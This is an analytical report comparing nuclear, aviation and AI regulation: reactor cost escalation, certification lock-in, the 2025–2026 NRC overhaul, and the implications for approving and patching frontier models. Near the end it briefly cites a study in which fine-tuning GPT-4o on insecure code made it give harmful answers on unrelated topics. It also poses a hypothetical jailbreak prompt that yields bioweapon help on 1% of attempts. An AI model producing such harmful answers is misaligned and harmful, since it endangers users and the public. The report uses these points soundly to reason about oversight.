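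Koomey and colleagues criticized almost every part of this study. They pointed out that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, and that South Korea, the only country where costs fell in the modern era, had figures that came from the utility and were not independently audited. They also considered the small demonstration reactors of the 1950s irrelevant to modern ones. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics were confusing trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

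Overnight costs are useful for asking whether regulation made builders do more work because they exclude changes in interest rates, although buyers do have to pay interest, as critics point out. The doubts about the Korean figures are harder to dismiss. In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute returned to the study in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, which argues that regulation was the main reason costs rose. The original study supports the weaker conclusion that costs depend heavily on each country's institutions.

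*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that nuclear construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and stayed roughly level afterwards. Over about four decades, construction costs rose around tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Chinese builders usually finish in five to six years. Liu and colleagues mainly credit Chinese factories, which make some components for half the price of imports, but also cite stable rules and cheap state loans.

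China adopted advanced safety features faster after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and its costs still did not rise sharply. This suggests that a country can make reactors safer without the cost escalation seen in the United States if it plans the improvements into new designs. However, the figures come from public sources in China, where the state owns the builders, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified Chinese costs are largely missing. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Pielke cites a fall from about $5,180 per kilowatt for an early plant to about $1,300 for recent ones, which is a drop of three-quarters rather than half.

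### Weak demand and poor management

American utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that electricity use would keep growing at about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to between 2% and 3%. At 2.5%, demand rises by only 28% in a decade, so a utility that had planned for a doubling needed just over a quarter of the new capacity. Many utilities therefore cancelled or postponed reactors, and every postponement added to interest costs. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* adds that rising electricity prices in the mid-1970s led to closer scrutiny of utilities' spending.

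France overestimated demand as well. In *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009), Grubler notes that planners in 1973 expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. After 1981 the French slowed reactor construction to keep their skilled workers employed, not because a safety regulator had asked them to.

Management also affected costs. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves had lower costs and got better with practice. Utilities that hired contractors to manage it often paid them their costs plus a fee, which gave the contractors little reason to save money. Companies also expected bigger reactors to be cheaper, but the extra construction time cost more than the larger size saved.

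The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida shows how much projects varied under the same federal rules. It was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, yet its builders finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. A well-run project could evidently cope with the new requirements, but this doesn't show that other utilities could have done the same, since their designs and sites were different.

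### How much of the increase was regulation

No study has measured regulation's share of the total cost increase. The Energy Information Administration could not measure regulatory change directly, so it used construction time as a stand-in for several factors, including design changes, safety retrofits and low productivity. It found that three-quarters of the real cost increase came from using more labour, materials, equipment and land. Both safety rules and poor site management can increase the use of all these.

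The most direct estimate comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues' study of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radiation in after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, another 30% to research and redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to other declines in on-site performance.

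The 30% attributed to safety is partly a judgement, because the researchers had to decide how to divide a fall in productivity among simultaneous causes. The figure probably leaves out some of the cost of safety. For example, they counted the much thicker steel shell required by a new cooling system as redesign, even though the system needed less human intervention in an emergency. Extending the estimate to a whole plant is risky, since the construction costs they analysed were only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

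Comparing the US with France gives a rough upper limit on regulation's share of the increase in American costs. If American costs had risen by the same factor of 2.5 as French costs, they would have gone from $700 to $1,750 per kilowatt instead of $3,100. The remaining $1,350 is 56% of the increase. But the French increase took much longer. Grubler cites a French estimate of 4.4% a year, and at that rate American costs would have reached only about $990 in eight years, leaving 88% of the increase unexplained. Both percentages include the effects of bad management and everything else that was worse in the US, so regulation's share must be smaller unless French rules were also a major cost.

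Regulation therefore probably caused between a third and two-thirds of the American cost increase. The evidence doesn't justify a narrower range, and the true share could lie outside it. Touran (2020) reports a lower figure for retrofits alone. Retrofits raised plants' capital costs by about 28%, and regulators were responsible for 62% of that, an increase of about 17%. Only 12% of the retrofit cost was due to Three Mile Island.

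Safety rules helped end the construction of new American reactors, but other causes also contributed a lot. Utilities might have paid the higher price if they had expected strong demand, and even under stable rules, some might have cancelled reactors because they didn't need the electricity. Nuclear power is a reasonable warning that regulation can contribute to a de facto pause, but it is weak evidence that strict rules are enough to cause one.

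### What could happen to an AI model

Much of what made reactors expensive has no equivalent in AI. A developer doesn't have to pour concrete or build each copy of a model at a different site, and it can copy a trained model almost for free. But changing the rules partway through a project, which also raised the cost of reactors, could raise the cost of AI development too.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each. The run costs $7.2 million a day, or $648 million in total. On day 60, a regulator bans a type of training data that the model has already learned from. If the developer has to start again, it loses $432 million. If the regulator instead requires a test that the developer can run after training, the developer may lose only a few days.

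Chips can also sit idle, like the electricians who had to wait. A 30-day wait for permission to continue would cost $216 million if all the chips sat idle. But developers can switch chips to other work much more easily than a builder can repurpose a half-finished reactor. If 80% of the chips covered their cost by serving customers, the wait would cost about $43 million. A law that froze all of a company's training and internal use at once would make it harder to switch chips to other work.

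Interest matters less because training is so short. At 10% a year, financing this run would add only about $8 million by the end of training. Waiting another five years for approval would add almost $400 million more, but the developer would probably lose far more in sales, because a five-year-old model would have few customers. A reactor that opens five years late can still sell electricity for decades.

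The nuclear industry's lack of a standard design partly applies to frontier AI. Developers change their models from one generation to the next, so they may have to produce much of the safety evidence again, and assessors may ask for different evidence each time. But frontier developers mostly manage their own training, as the more successful utilities managed their own construction, and they pay for their own overruns. They also have not faced anything like the collapse in demand growth that hit the utilities, so stopping them would depend more on regulation.

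An ALARA rule could be much more demanding for AI than for reactors. On the earlier estimate that extinction would cost $96 quadrillion, reducing its probability by one in a billion is worth

96 quadrillion ÷ 1 billion = $96 million.

A regulator could therefore require a $96 million safeguard that reduced the risk of extinction by an amount nobody could measure, and then require another. A nuclear operator can show that a filter isn't worth its price because radiation doses are measurable, but an AI developer would have great difficulty showing that about a safeguard. A fixed standard would avoid this problem, provided someone could write one that models could meet.

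Legislators could prevent most of the rework by holding each model to the rules in force when its training began. Similarly, the FAA generally judges a new airliner by the rules in force on the date of application, for up to five years. A training run lasts months, so freezing the rules would delay new ones much less than it does in aviation. The freeze would still need an exception for serious dangers discovered during training, and a regulator that used the exception often would bring back the uncertainty that made reactors so expensive to build.

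## How certification costs keep old designs in service

Letting a project keep the rules it started under protects the developer from rework. But aviation regulators usually let manufacturers keep building an approved design under its original rules for as long as they want, which can keep a worse design on the market. A safer replacement has to earn back the cost of a new approval, which the old design doesn't. If the improvement can't earn enough to cover that cost, the old design stays in use, a result called lock-in.

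Approval costs about the same whether the maker sells ten units or ten thousand, so the cost is harder to recover in a small market. If it cost $20 million to get a safer aircraft engine approved, and the maker earned an extra $5,000 on each one, it would have to sell 4,000 engines to break even. According to AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance*, manufacturers built 17,032 piston-engined aircraft in 1978 but only 1,139 in 2018. If the new engine went into a quarter of them, the maker would break even in under a year at the 1978 rate, but would need 14 years at the 2018 rate, before interest.

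### Light aircraft and their instruments

American regulators approved the Cessna 172, a four-seat trainer, in 1955. Its manufacturer still sells it under the same type certificate, with modern screens but an engine from a family that dates from the 1950s. In the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013*, Congress found that the average small airplane in the United States was 40 years old and blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of new designs.

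FAA Safety Briefing (2019), the agency's magazine for pilots, reports that nobody was making new trainers in the early 1990s because of both certification costs and the fear of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress limited lawsuits over older aircraft, and Cessna then resumed production of the 172. Two newer companies, Cirrus and Diamond, got entirely new designs approved under the old certification rules, so those rules were not prohibitive. Still, Cessna's return to a design it had already certified fits the lock-in explanation.

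The instruments in these aircraft are a clearer case. A pilot in cloud can't see the horizon and relies on an attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banking, climbing or diving. In many light aircraft, an engine-driven pump draws air through the instrument to spin a gyroscope. The FAA's *Replacement of Vacuum Driven Attitude Indicators* (2015) gives the average time between failures as a few hundred hours. When the system fails, the gyroscope slows gradually, so the pilot may go on trusting a false reading. A 2001 FAA study found that vacuum system failures were a significant cause of, or contributor to, fatal accidents in cloud.

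Electronic indicators avoid the most common fault, a worn bearing, and may last much longer. But when electronic displays were new, the FAA doubted their reliability, so it required anyone who installed an electronic display system to keep a separate standby indicator. People often misclassified simple electronic replacements as full display systems, so owners who wanted to replace an unreliable instrument faced the cost of two new ones. The FAA called this an "unintended consequence".

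Owners of home-built aircraft, which need no type certificate, could already buy cheap electronic instruments. AOPA's *Life-saving revisions to certification rules gain traction* gives the example of an angle-of-attack indicator, which helps pilots avoid a stall, in which the wing loses lift. The indicator cost about $800 for an uncertified aircraft and up to ten times that for a certified one. AOPA, which represents aircraft owners and pilots, also counted more than 81,000 certified piston aircraft worth less than $40,000 each, with an average value of $25,800. For an aircraft of that average value, an $8,000 indicator would cost 31% of the aircraft's value, compared with 3% for the $800 version.

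Pete Bunce, the head of the manufacturers' association, made the same complaint in AVweb's *Avionics Outlook*, saying the regulatory process was "defeating the purpose for which it was set up". His members stood to gain from cheaper approval, but the price of approved equipment did reduce safety, because it discouraged owners from buying a device that helps prevent stalls. Stalls that lead to a loss of control are the most common cause of fatal accidents in small airplanes, according to the FAA (2016).

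### What the 2013 committee found, and what the FAA changed

The rules for small airplanes, known as Part 23, began in the 1930s as fairly general performance requirements. Over the decades the FAA added detailed design rules, often in response to a particular problem or accident. When manufacturers began building fast, complex light aircraft, the agency borrowed stricter rules from those for airliners, and some of these ended up applying to slow, simple aircraft too. AOPA complained that the FAA likewise applied much the same verification standards to avionics software for light aircraft as to software for airliners.

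In 2011 the FAA asked a committee to review Part 23. The committee's goal, AOPA reported, was to double safety and halve costs. It reported in 2013 that most of the industry saw avoiding novel designs and test methods as the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new design. A manufacturer that tried something new often needed exemptions or special conditions, and it couldn't predict how long the FAA would take to settle them. The committee also called detailed design rules a major barrier both to safer new aircraft and to safety improvements in old ones. AIN's *FAA Committee Releases Recommendations To Simplify GA Aircraft Certification Regs* (2013) counts 55 representatives on the committee, many of them from manufacturers, but regulators from Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and New Zealand also took part.

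The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) adopted most of the approach and took effect in August 2017. The new Part 23 states the results a manufacturer must achieve and lets it choose how to show compliance. For example, the old crash-protection rules dealt with components separately, while the new ones let a designer show that the aircraft as a whole protects its occupants. Manufacturers can follow industry standards that the FAA has accepted, use most of the old detailed rules, or propose their own method.

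The reform shows how slowly a regulator can remove a barrier even when almost everyone agrees it should go. The change took about nine years from the start of the FAA's review in 2008, and the FAA missed Congress's December 2015 deadline by a year.

The agency's Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification rule, or MOSAIC, goes further for the simplest aircraft. Since 2004, manufacturers of "light-sport" aircraft have been able to declare that a design meets industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. The category originally covered only very light aircraft with one or two seats. DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025) explains that the new rule removes the weight limit and allows airplanes with up to four seats. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet* (2025) justifies this expansion with 20 years of safety data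 from the original, narrower category.

### Whether the reforms brought safer equipment into use

The evidence is good for instruments and poor for whole aircraft.

| Reform | What it made easier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator policy, 2015 | Replacing vacuum instruments in aircraft under 6,000 pounds, usually as a minor change | Electronic indicators for about $2,000 by 2016 |
| Policy on safety equipment that the rules don't require, 2016 | Approving low-risk additions | About a dozen approvals by February 2019 |
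| Part 23 rewrite, 2017 | Approving new designs and modifications | Cheaper autopilots and instruments, according to a manufacturer |
| MOSAIC, 2025 | Selling larger aircraft without a type certificate | Too early to tell, since the aircraft rules changed only in July 2026 |

In April 2016 the FAA approved an electronic attitude indicator from Dynon for some Cessna and Piper aircraft. It cost less than $2,300 and was the first such product allowed in certified aircraft without the FAA's standard equipment approval, according to AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016). Garmin's similar G5 followed that year. AOPA says such equipment would once have cost tens of thousands of dollars for a certified aircraft, but the approved G5 cost little more than $2,000.

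The FAA's smaller policy changes, which needed no new regulation, probably did much to get Garmin's G5 into certified aircraft. A Garmin executive later credited the Part 23 rewrite for the success of the G5 and a low-cost autopilot, but the rewrite can't explain how the G5 first reached certified aircraft, because Garmin was selling the approved version a year before the new rules took effect.

The 2016 policy on optional equipment had more mixed results. Croft reports in *Seeing NORSEE Benefits* that one company got its first approval in six weeks instead of the usual 18 to 24 months, but for a simple product, a sun visor. The maker of a small multi-function display expected to save about 90% of the approval cost but could not promise to save time. The FAA excluded complex autopilots because they move the aircraft's main controls. An autopilot can keep an overworked pilot from losing control,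 so the policy left out one of the more useful safety devices.

Few new aircraft have appeared. Bye Aerospace, which is developing an electric trainer, called the rewrite "a complete game-changer" in 2019, but by 2025 the FAA still had not certified the aircraft. The rewrite did less for aircraft already flying. According to Flying's *FAA Revises Part 23*, it apparently offered their owners little relief, and in July 2018 the FAA's *GA Fleet Modernization* still acknowledged that the agency's own rules contained "real and perceived barriers" to safety improvements.

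When the FAA proposed rewriting Part 23, it expected the change to save only $12.6 million over 20 years, or about $630,000 a year across the industry, and its final estimate was lower. It put the safety benefits at $19.6 million, equivalent to preventing about two deaths at the value the government then placed on a life. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Part 23 was holding back an industry. But they may miss the main cost of lock-in, because the value of aircraft that manufacturers never tried to build is hard to estimate.

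It is also hard to show that the cheaper instruments have saved lives, because pilots began carrying tablets with weather and terrain maps in the same years, and training also changed. Some benefit seems very likely, since the old instruments contributed to fatal accidents and the new ones fail less often, but its size is unknown.

### The 737 and the changed-product rule

The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 in December 1967, and Boeing has certified every later version, including the MAX, as an amendment to the same type certificate. Before 2000, a manufacturer that modified an approved aircraft could usually certify the change under the original rules unless the FAA objected. That year the agency reversed this presumption with the changed-product rule. The manufacturer must now meet the rules in force when it applies for the change, but it can keep older rules if the change is not significant,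 for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the new rules would add little safety or be impractical. For aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, such as the Cessna 172, the old presumption mostly still applies.

The exceptions can be worth a lot of money. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that meeting the newer crew-alerting rule on the MAX would be impractical. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had put the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion, mostly for pilot training. Because Boeing kept the old airframe, which sits low to the ground, it had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with the flight-control program that later contributed to the two crashes.

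Certification was only one reason for reusing the design. A completely new airliner would have cost Boeing many billions of dollars even with no regulator, and would have taken years longer while Airbus sold its own re-engined A320. Airlines also wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly with little extra training. Boeing promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. That incentive came from the rules on pilot training rather than aircraft certification.

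In 1988 the FAA began requiring newly designed airliners to have seats that withstand 16 times the force of gravity in a crash test. The older standard was nine times. Manufacturers could legally keep building older designs with the weaker seats for another 21 years, until a separate rule required the stronger ones in all newly built airliners from October 2009. Regulators can end this kind of lock-in by setting an expiry date for the old standard, but then they have to impose the cost openly.

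### Analogue controls in reactors

Most American reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and many still use analogue circuits to detect a dangerous condition and shut the reactor down. Digital replacements can check themselves for faults and need less manual testing. But as with spare flight computers, one software error can disable every redundant channel at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore asks for much more evidence about a digital system than about an analogue one.

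Operators can make many changes to a plant without the commission's permission, as long as the changes don't create a new kind of malfunction or noticeably increase the chance of an accident. A shared software error could count as a new kind of malfunction, so operators often couldn't use this route for digital safety systems. Duke Energy first applied to install one at its Oconee plant in South Carolina in 2005. It withdrew the application, tried again in 2008, and received approval in 2010. Pacific Gas and Electric applied in 2011 to replace the protection electronics at Diablo Canyon in California. By the time the commission approved the replacement, in late 2016, the company had decided to close the plant and never installed the new system.

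The market is even smaller than the one for light aircraft. The United States has fewer than 100 reactors, and they differ so much that reusing one plant's approval at another may take a lot of new work. Constellation, another operator, has estimated that converting the two reactors at its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania would cost $167 million.

It is harder to show that this lock-in has made anyone less safe. Old parts wear out and become hard to replace, but reactors have several independent channels, and technicians test them often enough to catch most failures. Problems with new equipment have also justified some of the commission's caution. In 1994, engineers at the Turkey Point plant in Florida found that an error in digital equipment could have stopped emergency systems from starting automatically while the equipment tested itself.

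### The case for leaving old designs alone

A long service record provides stronger evidence of safety than any test programme can. If a fleet has flown 100 million hours without a particular failure, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that the failure happens less than once in 33 million hours. If a new design has flown 1,000 test hours without that failure, the same rule shows only that it happens less than once in 333 hours. This difference in evidence gives a regulator a real reason to require proof that the new design is safe.

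Some experience with light aircraft supports this. The FAA (2011) noted that most "simple, proven" airplane designs carry little risk. Cirrus aircraft had an entirely new design and a whole-airframe parachute, yet their fatal accident rate in the early years was no better than that of light aircraft generally. It improved after pilots received better training in when to use the parachute. The version of the 737 before the MAX is a heavily modified 1960s design and has one of the best safety records of any airliner.

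But this argument supports keeping an old design only if its record is good. The vacuum attitude indicator's very long record showed that it kept failing. A record also applies only to the conditions in which the aircraft flew. Millions of 737 flights provided a lot of evidence about the wings and fuselage but none about new software that could push the nose down. The changed-product rule is meant to account for this by separating the parts that a change affects from those it doesn't, and the MAX shows how important it is to separate them correctly.

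### A safety fix that has to wait

Frontier models have many more customers than light aircraft, so a developer can more easily recover the cost of getting one approved. Developers also replace their models within months, and few customers would want one that is decades old. Lock-in could still be a serious problem for safety fixes, because a fix brings in little new revenue and is most valuable in the first few days.

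Suppose a regulator has approved a model, and two months later a tester finds a prompt that gets it to help with a biological weapon on 1% of attempts. The developer retrains the model for two weeks and lowers the rate to 0.1%, but the law treats any change to the weights as a new model, which takes 90 days to review. If people make 200 such attempts a day, the approved model will help 180 times during the review, compared with 18 for the corrected one. The regulator could order the old model withdrawn in the meantime, but then every serious flaw would take a model off the market for three months, which would discourage developers from looking for flaws.

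Releasing the correction immediately is risky too, because retraining can damage something that worked before. Suppose a bad round of retraining would create a new weakness that adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and the chance of this is q. Immediate release does less harm on average if

0.1% + (q × 5%) < 1%, so q < 18%.

A few days of testing could probably bring the chance of such an obvious problem well below 18%. Testing that short would do much less to rule out a rare but catastrophic problem, and the calculation would be very different if the new weakness could be hundreds of times worse than the old one.

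A rule for minor changes would clearly help with one type of fix, in which the developer leaves the weights alone and adds a separate filter to block the dangerous requests, much like the optional equipment that the FAA approves quickly. The filter may block some harmless requests, but if it misses a dangerous one, the model is no more dangerous than the version the regulator already approved. A regulator could therefore allow such a fix the same day.

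Retraining is more like changing the autopilot, since it alters the part that controls everything else. Aviation can often limit a review to the components a change affects, but a model uses the same weights for every task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and found that it also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A regulator therefore can't assume a small amount of retraining is a minor change.

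It could still let the developer release an urgent correction after a fixed set of tests and finish the full review afterwards. The FAA does something comparable when it orders airlines to repair a dangerous fault within days. AI developers have one advantage, because they can restore the previous version of a model within minutes if the correction goes wrong. That doesn't work if users have downloaded the weights, and it can't undo harm already done.

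An easier route for small changes would also tempt developers to use it for improvements. If each monthly update added 1 point on Epoch AI's index, a developer could gain 12 points a year without a full review, almost as much as the whole frontier now gains in a year. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each update with the last model it fully reviewed, not with the previous update, and require a new review once the total gain reached, say, 3 points. A developer adding a point a month would then need a full review every three months. Corrections that added no capability would not count toward the limit.

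## How nuclear licensing and other rules were loosened when demand rose

The FAA took about nine years to rewrite its rules for small airplanes, which are a small market. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is trying to rewrite nearly all of its rules in about two years, while technology companies are looking for electricity for their data centres. If regulators usually loosen their rules once demand is high enough, certification might slow frontier AI for only a few years.

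### From the ADVANCE Act to a full rewrite

Congress acted first, with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2. The act required the NRC to lower its fees for advanced reactors and to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily.

President Trump went much further in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also required the agency to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep old ones running within 12. According to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order enforced these deadlines with fixed caps on fees, so the agency could lose money on a late review.

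Other orders let developers avoid the NRC at first, by allowing the Energy Department to authorise test reactors and the military to have reactors built for its own use. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes a White House official saying the reactors would power defence facilities and AI data centres. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for small reactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

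The NRC normally handles three to six new rules a year and spends five to seven years on each, but by May 2026 it had 33 under way. It had already finished Part 53, a licensing framework for every type of reactor. In October it agreed to let applicants reuse safety data from Energy Department and military reactors. In November it moved to limit its committee of outside safety experts mostly to "novel or noteworthy" issues (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026). Some of the biggest changes, including the plan to abolish the ALARA principle for radiation exposure, missed Trump's deadline of 23 November.

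| | Before | After | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new design | Almost 42 months for NuScale's first | 18 months, or 12 for a repeat design | Target |
| Contested hearing | Often years | 6, 12 or 18 months | Applies to hearings announced from 3 December |
| Permit for a very small reactor | No special route | 6–12 months | Proposed |
| Fee per hour of staff time, advanced reactors | $318 | $146 | In force since October 2025 |

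The review times come from Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), and the limits on hearings come from The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The fees are the NRC's rates for fiscal 2025.

Reviews were already getting faster before Trump's order. The NRC approved NuScale's second, larger design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. The approval came six days after Trump signed the order, so the order can't have sped up the review much.

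The lower fee reduces the total cost of licensing only slightly because, as with drugs, most of the cost is in producing the evidence. If a review takes 100,000 hours of staff time, the developer now pays $14.6 million instead of $31.8 million. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first application, so a saving of $17 million would have been about 3% of that.

Faster reviews also do little to speed up construction. The Vogtle reactors took about 16 years from application to completion, and the NRC's review took nearly four of those years. An 18-month review would have saved about two and a half years.

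### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program. Trump wanted three test reactors to go critical, or sustain a chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four did (Department of Energy, 2026), the last at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July.

That is slightly generous, because the order described a programme for reactors outside the national laboratories, and three of the four were at Idaho National Laboratory. Only Valar Atomics' reactor in Utah was outside the laboratory system, according to POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). One of the Idaho reactors also came from a successor programme. Still, Valar went from an empty site to a working chain reaction in nine months, which few people in the industry had thought possible.

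The tests produced almost no heat. Valar had hoped to generate power by July, but by mid-June it had managed only a "zero-power" test, after which it began raising the output. By 22 November three more reactors had gone critical, two of them at a federal research centre in Nevada and outside the department's pilot programmes. Antares, whose reactor was the first of the four, has since taken it apart to make room for one it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027.

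To meet the deadline, the department rewrote its own safety orders and showed them to the companies before the public knew about them. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut more than 750 pages from the orders, about two-thirds of their length. They loosened requirements for guards, groundwater and record-keeping, and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers a mandatory accident investigation. The department said the changes would not jeopardise safety. It had put the orders online by late February, after NPR revealed them.

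The absence of accidents since then is very little evidence of safety. If all seven reactors had run continuously for 100 days each, they would have built up about 1.9 reactor-years. By the 3/p rule, an accident-free record of that length would rule out only serious accident rates above about 1.6 a year for each reactor, compared with the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000 years.

Supporters reply that collecting safety statistics was never the purpose. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that many earlier nuclear projects went straight from a paper design to a full-scale commercial plant, so mistakes appeared when they were most expensive to fix. It makes sense for companies to start with small reactors that hold little radioactive material, as aircraft makers start with prototypes.

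Since 25 November, applicants have been able to use the test results to support an application to the NRC for a commercial licence, provided that they explain how the commercial reactor differs from the one they tested. Opponents fear that this will bypass independent review. The agency answered that nothing in the rule allows it to skip its own review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. But it may not have the staff to do that review well. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* counted more than 400 people who had left the agency since Trump took office, many of them experienced safety staff.

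### How much of the pressure came from AI

Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, in August 2026 attributing the reforms to "urgent demand for more electricity" from AI, data centres and industry.

Power contracts show that the demand is real. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed five years earlier because it was losing money. Meta later signed a similar deal for power from a plant in Illinois, and Google signed one to restart a closed plant in Iowa. Several of the pilot companies want the same customers. Aalo Atomics, whose reactor was the fourth to go critical, is designing its commercial product for data centres, according to POWER Magazine's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*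 (2026).

But much of the loosening started before the AI boom. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the rule that became Part 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) explains. Senators introduced the ADVANCE Act in 2023, when its sponsors talked mostly about carbon emissions and competition with China and Russia. The NRC proposed exempting many routine decisions from environmental assessment in July 2024, and National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) notes that this was separate from Trump's order. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan first sought federal money to reopen it. The plant's main customers are rural electricity co-operatives.

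The Trump administration also loosens rules for industries that have nothing to do with AI. In its October final rule, the NRC discusses a general order, "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation", alongside the order on nuclear power.

New reactors can't meet much of the demand that officials cite. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so meeting the increase would take 18 to 50 of them, and nobody can build even one by 2028. Data centres will have to get most of that power elsewhere, mainly from gas.

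AI is therefore probably a better explanation for the haste of reform since 2025 than for its direction, which Congress had already set with large majorities. ProPublica gives AI a larger role, writing that the desire to power it is driving the whole overhaul. The evidence is too thin to quantify AI's role.

### Whether the old rules bought much safety

*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies tech companies' power, argues that AI companies' claims of urgency are undermining nuclear safety. Guerra and Khlaaf say the companies have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider long-established principles, such as keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), without a tested replacement. They also see conflicts of interest in AI companies investing in the nuclear firms they plan to buy power from. They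 object that the public would bear more radiation risk for no proven benefit.

Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise the use of language models to draft licensing documents. Microsoft says its tool cut the time-consuming part of Aalo's permitting work by 92%. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that people write these documents to work out whether the plant is safe, so a tool that writes them faster may remove the thinking that made them useful. AI safety cases could have the same problem if developers let their own models write them.

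Reformers answer that some of the old rules cost a lot and protected hardly anyone. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports the agency's view that ALARA led to subjective enforcement and spending without meaningful safety benefits. Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a 55 speed limit where drivers must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. The proposal would keep the legal dose limits the same.

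The numbers mostly support the reformers on everyday radiation. Suppose that without ALARA, 10,000 people near a plant each received an extra 0.01 rem a year, a tenth of the legal limit for the public. The standard model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, predicts about one extra cancer death every 20 years. No study could detect that difference, because about 40% of Americans get cancer anyway. At the NRC's figure of $5,200 per person-rem, preventing the extra exposure is worth $520,000 a year. A plant that spent $5 million a year to prevent it would spend nearly ten times what the NRC's formula justifies.

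This argument doesn't extend to accidents, which many of the other changes could affect. If weaker security and fewer reviewers raised the chance of a $200 billion accident from one in 100,000 a year to two in 100,000, the expected cost would rise by $2 million a year per reactor, about four times the harm from the extra radiation. Across the 94 reactors in the United States, there would be about one such accident every 500 years instead of every 1,000, so nobody would notice the change for a very long time.

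The NRC has also resisted some of the pressure that worries Guerra and Khlaaf. Trump told it to reconsider the standard radiation model and consider a fixed threshold below which a dose would count as safe. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency concluded that the science does not support such a threshold and kept the model, which also makes the rule easier to defend in court. But the agency's independence looks less secure. According to records obtained by ProPublica, Seth Cohen, now the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told officials at a 2025 meeting, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

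### Rockets and the EU's AI Act

Commercial spaceflight seems to fit the pattern, because the government proposed looser rules during a boom. FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026), a press release, says the agency authorised a record 204 launches and other space operations in fiscal 2025, and expects the annual number to rise from 214 in 2026 to 507 in 2036. In July it proposed waiving requirements under 13 laws, most of them environmental, for many launch and re-entry licences, while keeping safety requirements. Eight days after publishing the proposal, the agency had received more than 10,000 comments, according to its official record (FAA, 2026).

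Demand probably explains the timing. The proposal relies on a power to waive laws that Congress granted decades ago, and the FAA wants to use it this broadly only now that launches are booming. But launches boomed under the old rules, so those rules were never close to a de facto pause. The FAA also expects growth of about 9% a year, far slower than the growth of AI.

The European Union's postponement of its AI rules is closer to the subject but fits the pattern less well. The EU's AI Act was to impose new duties from August 2026 on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and from August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

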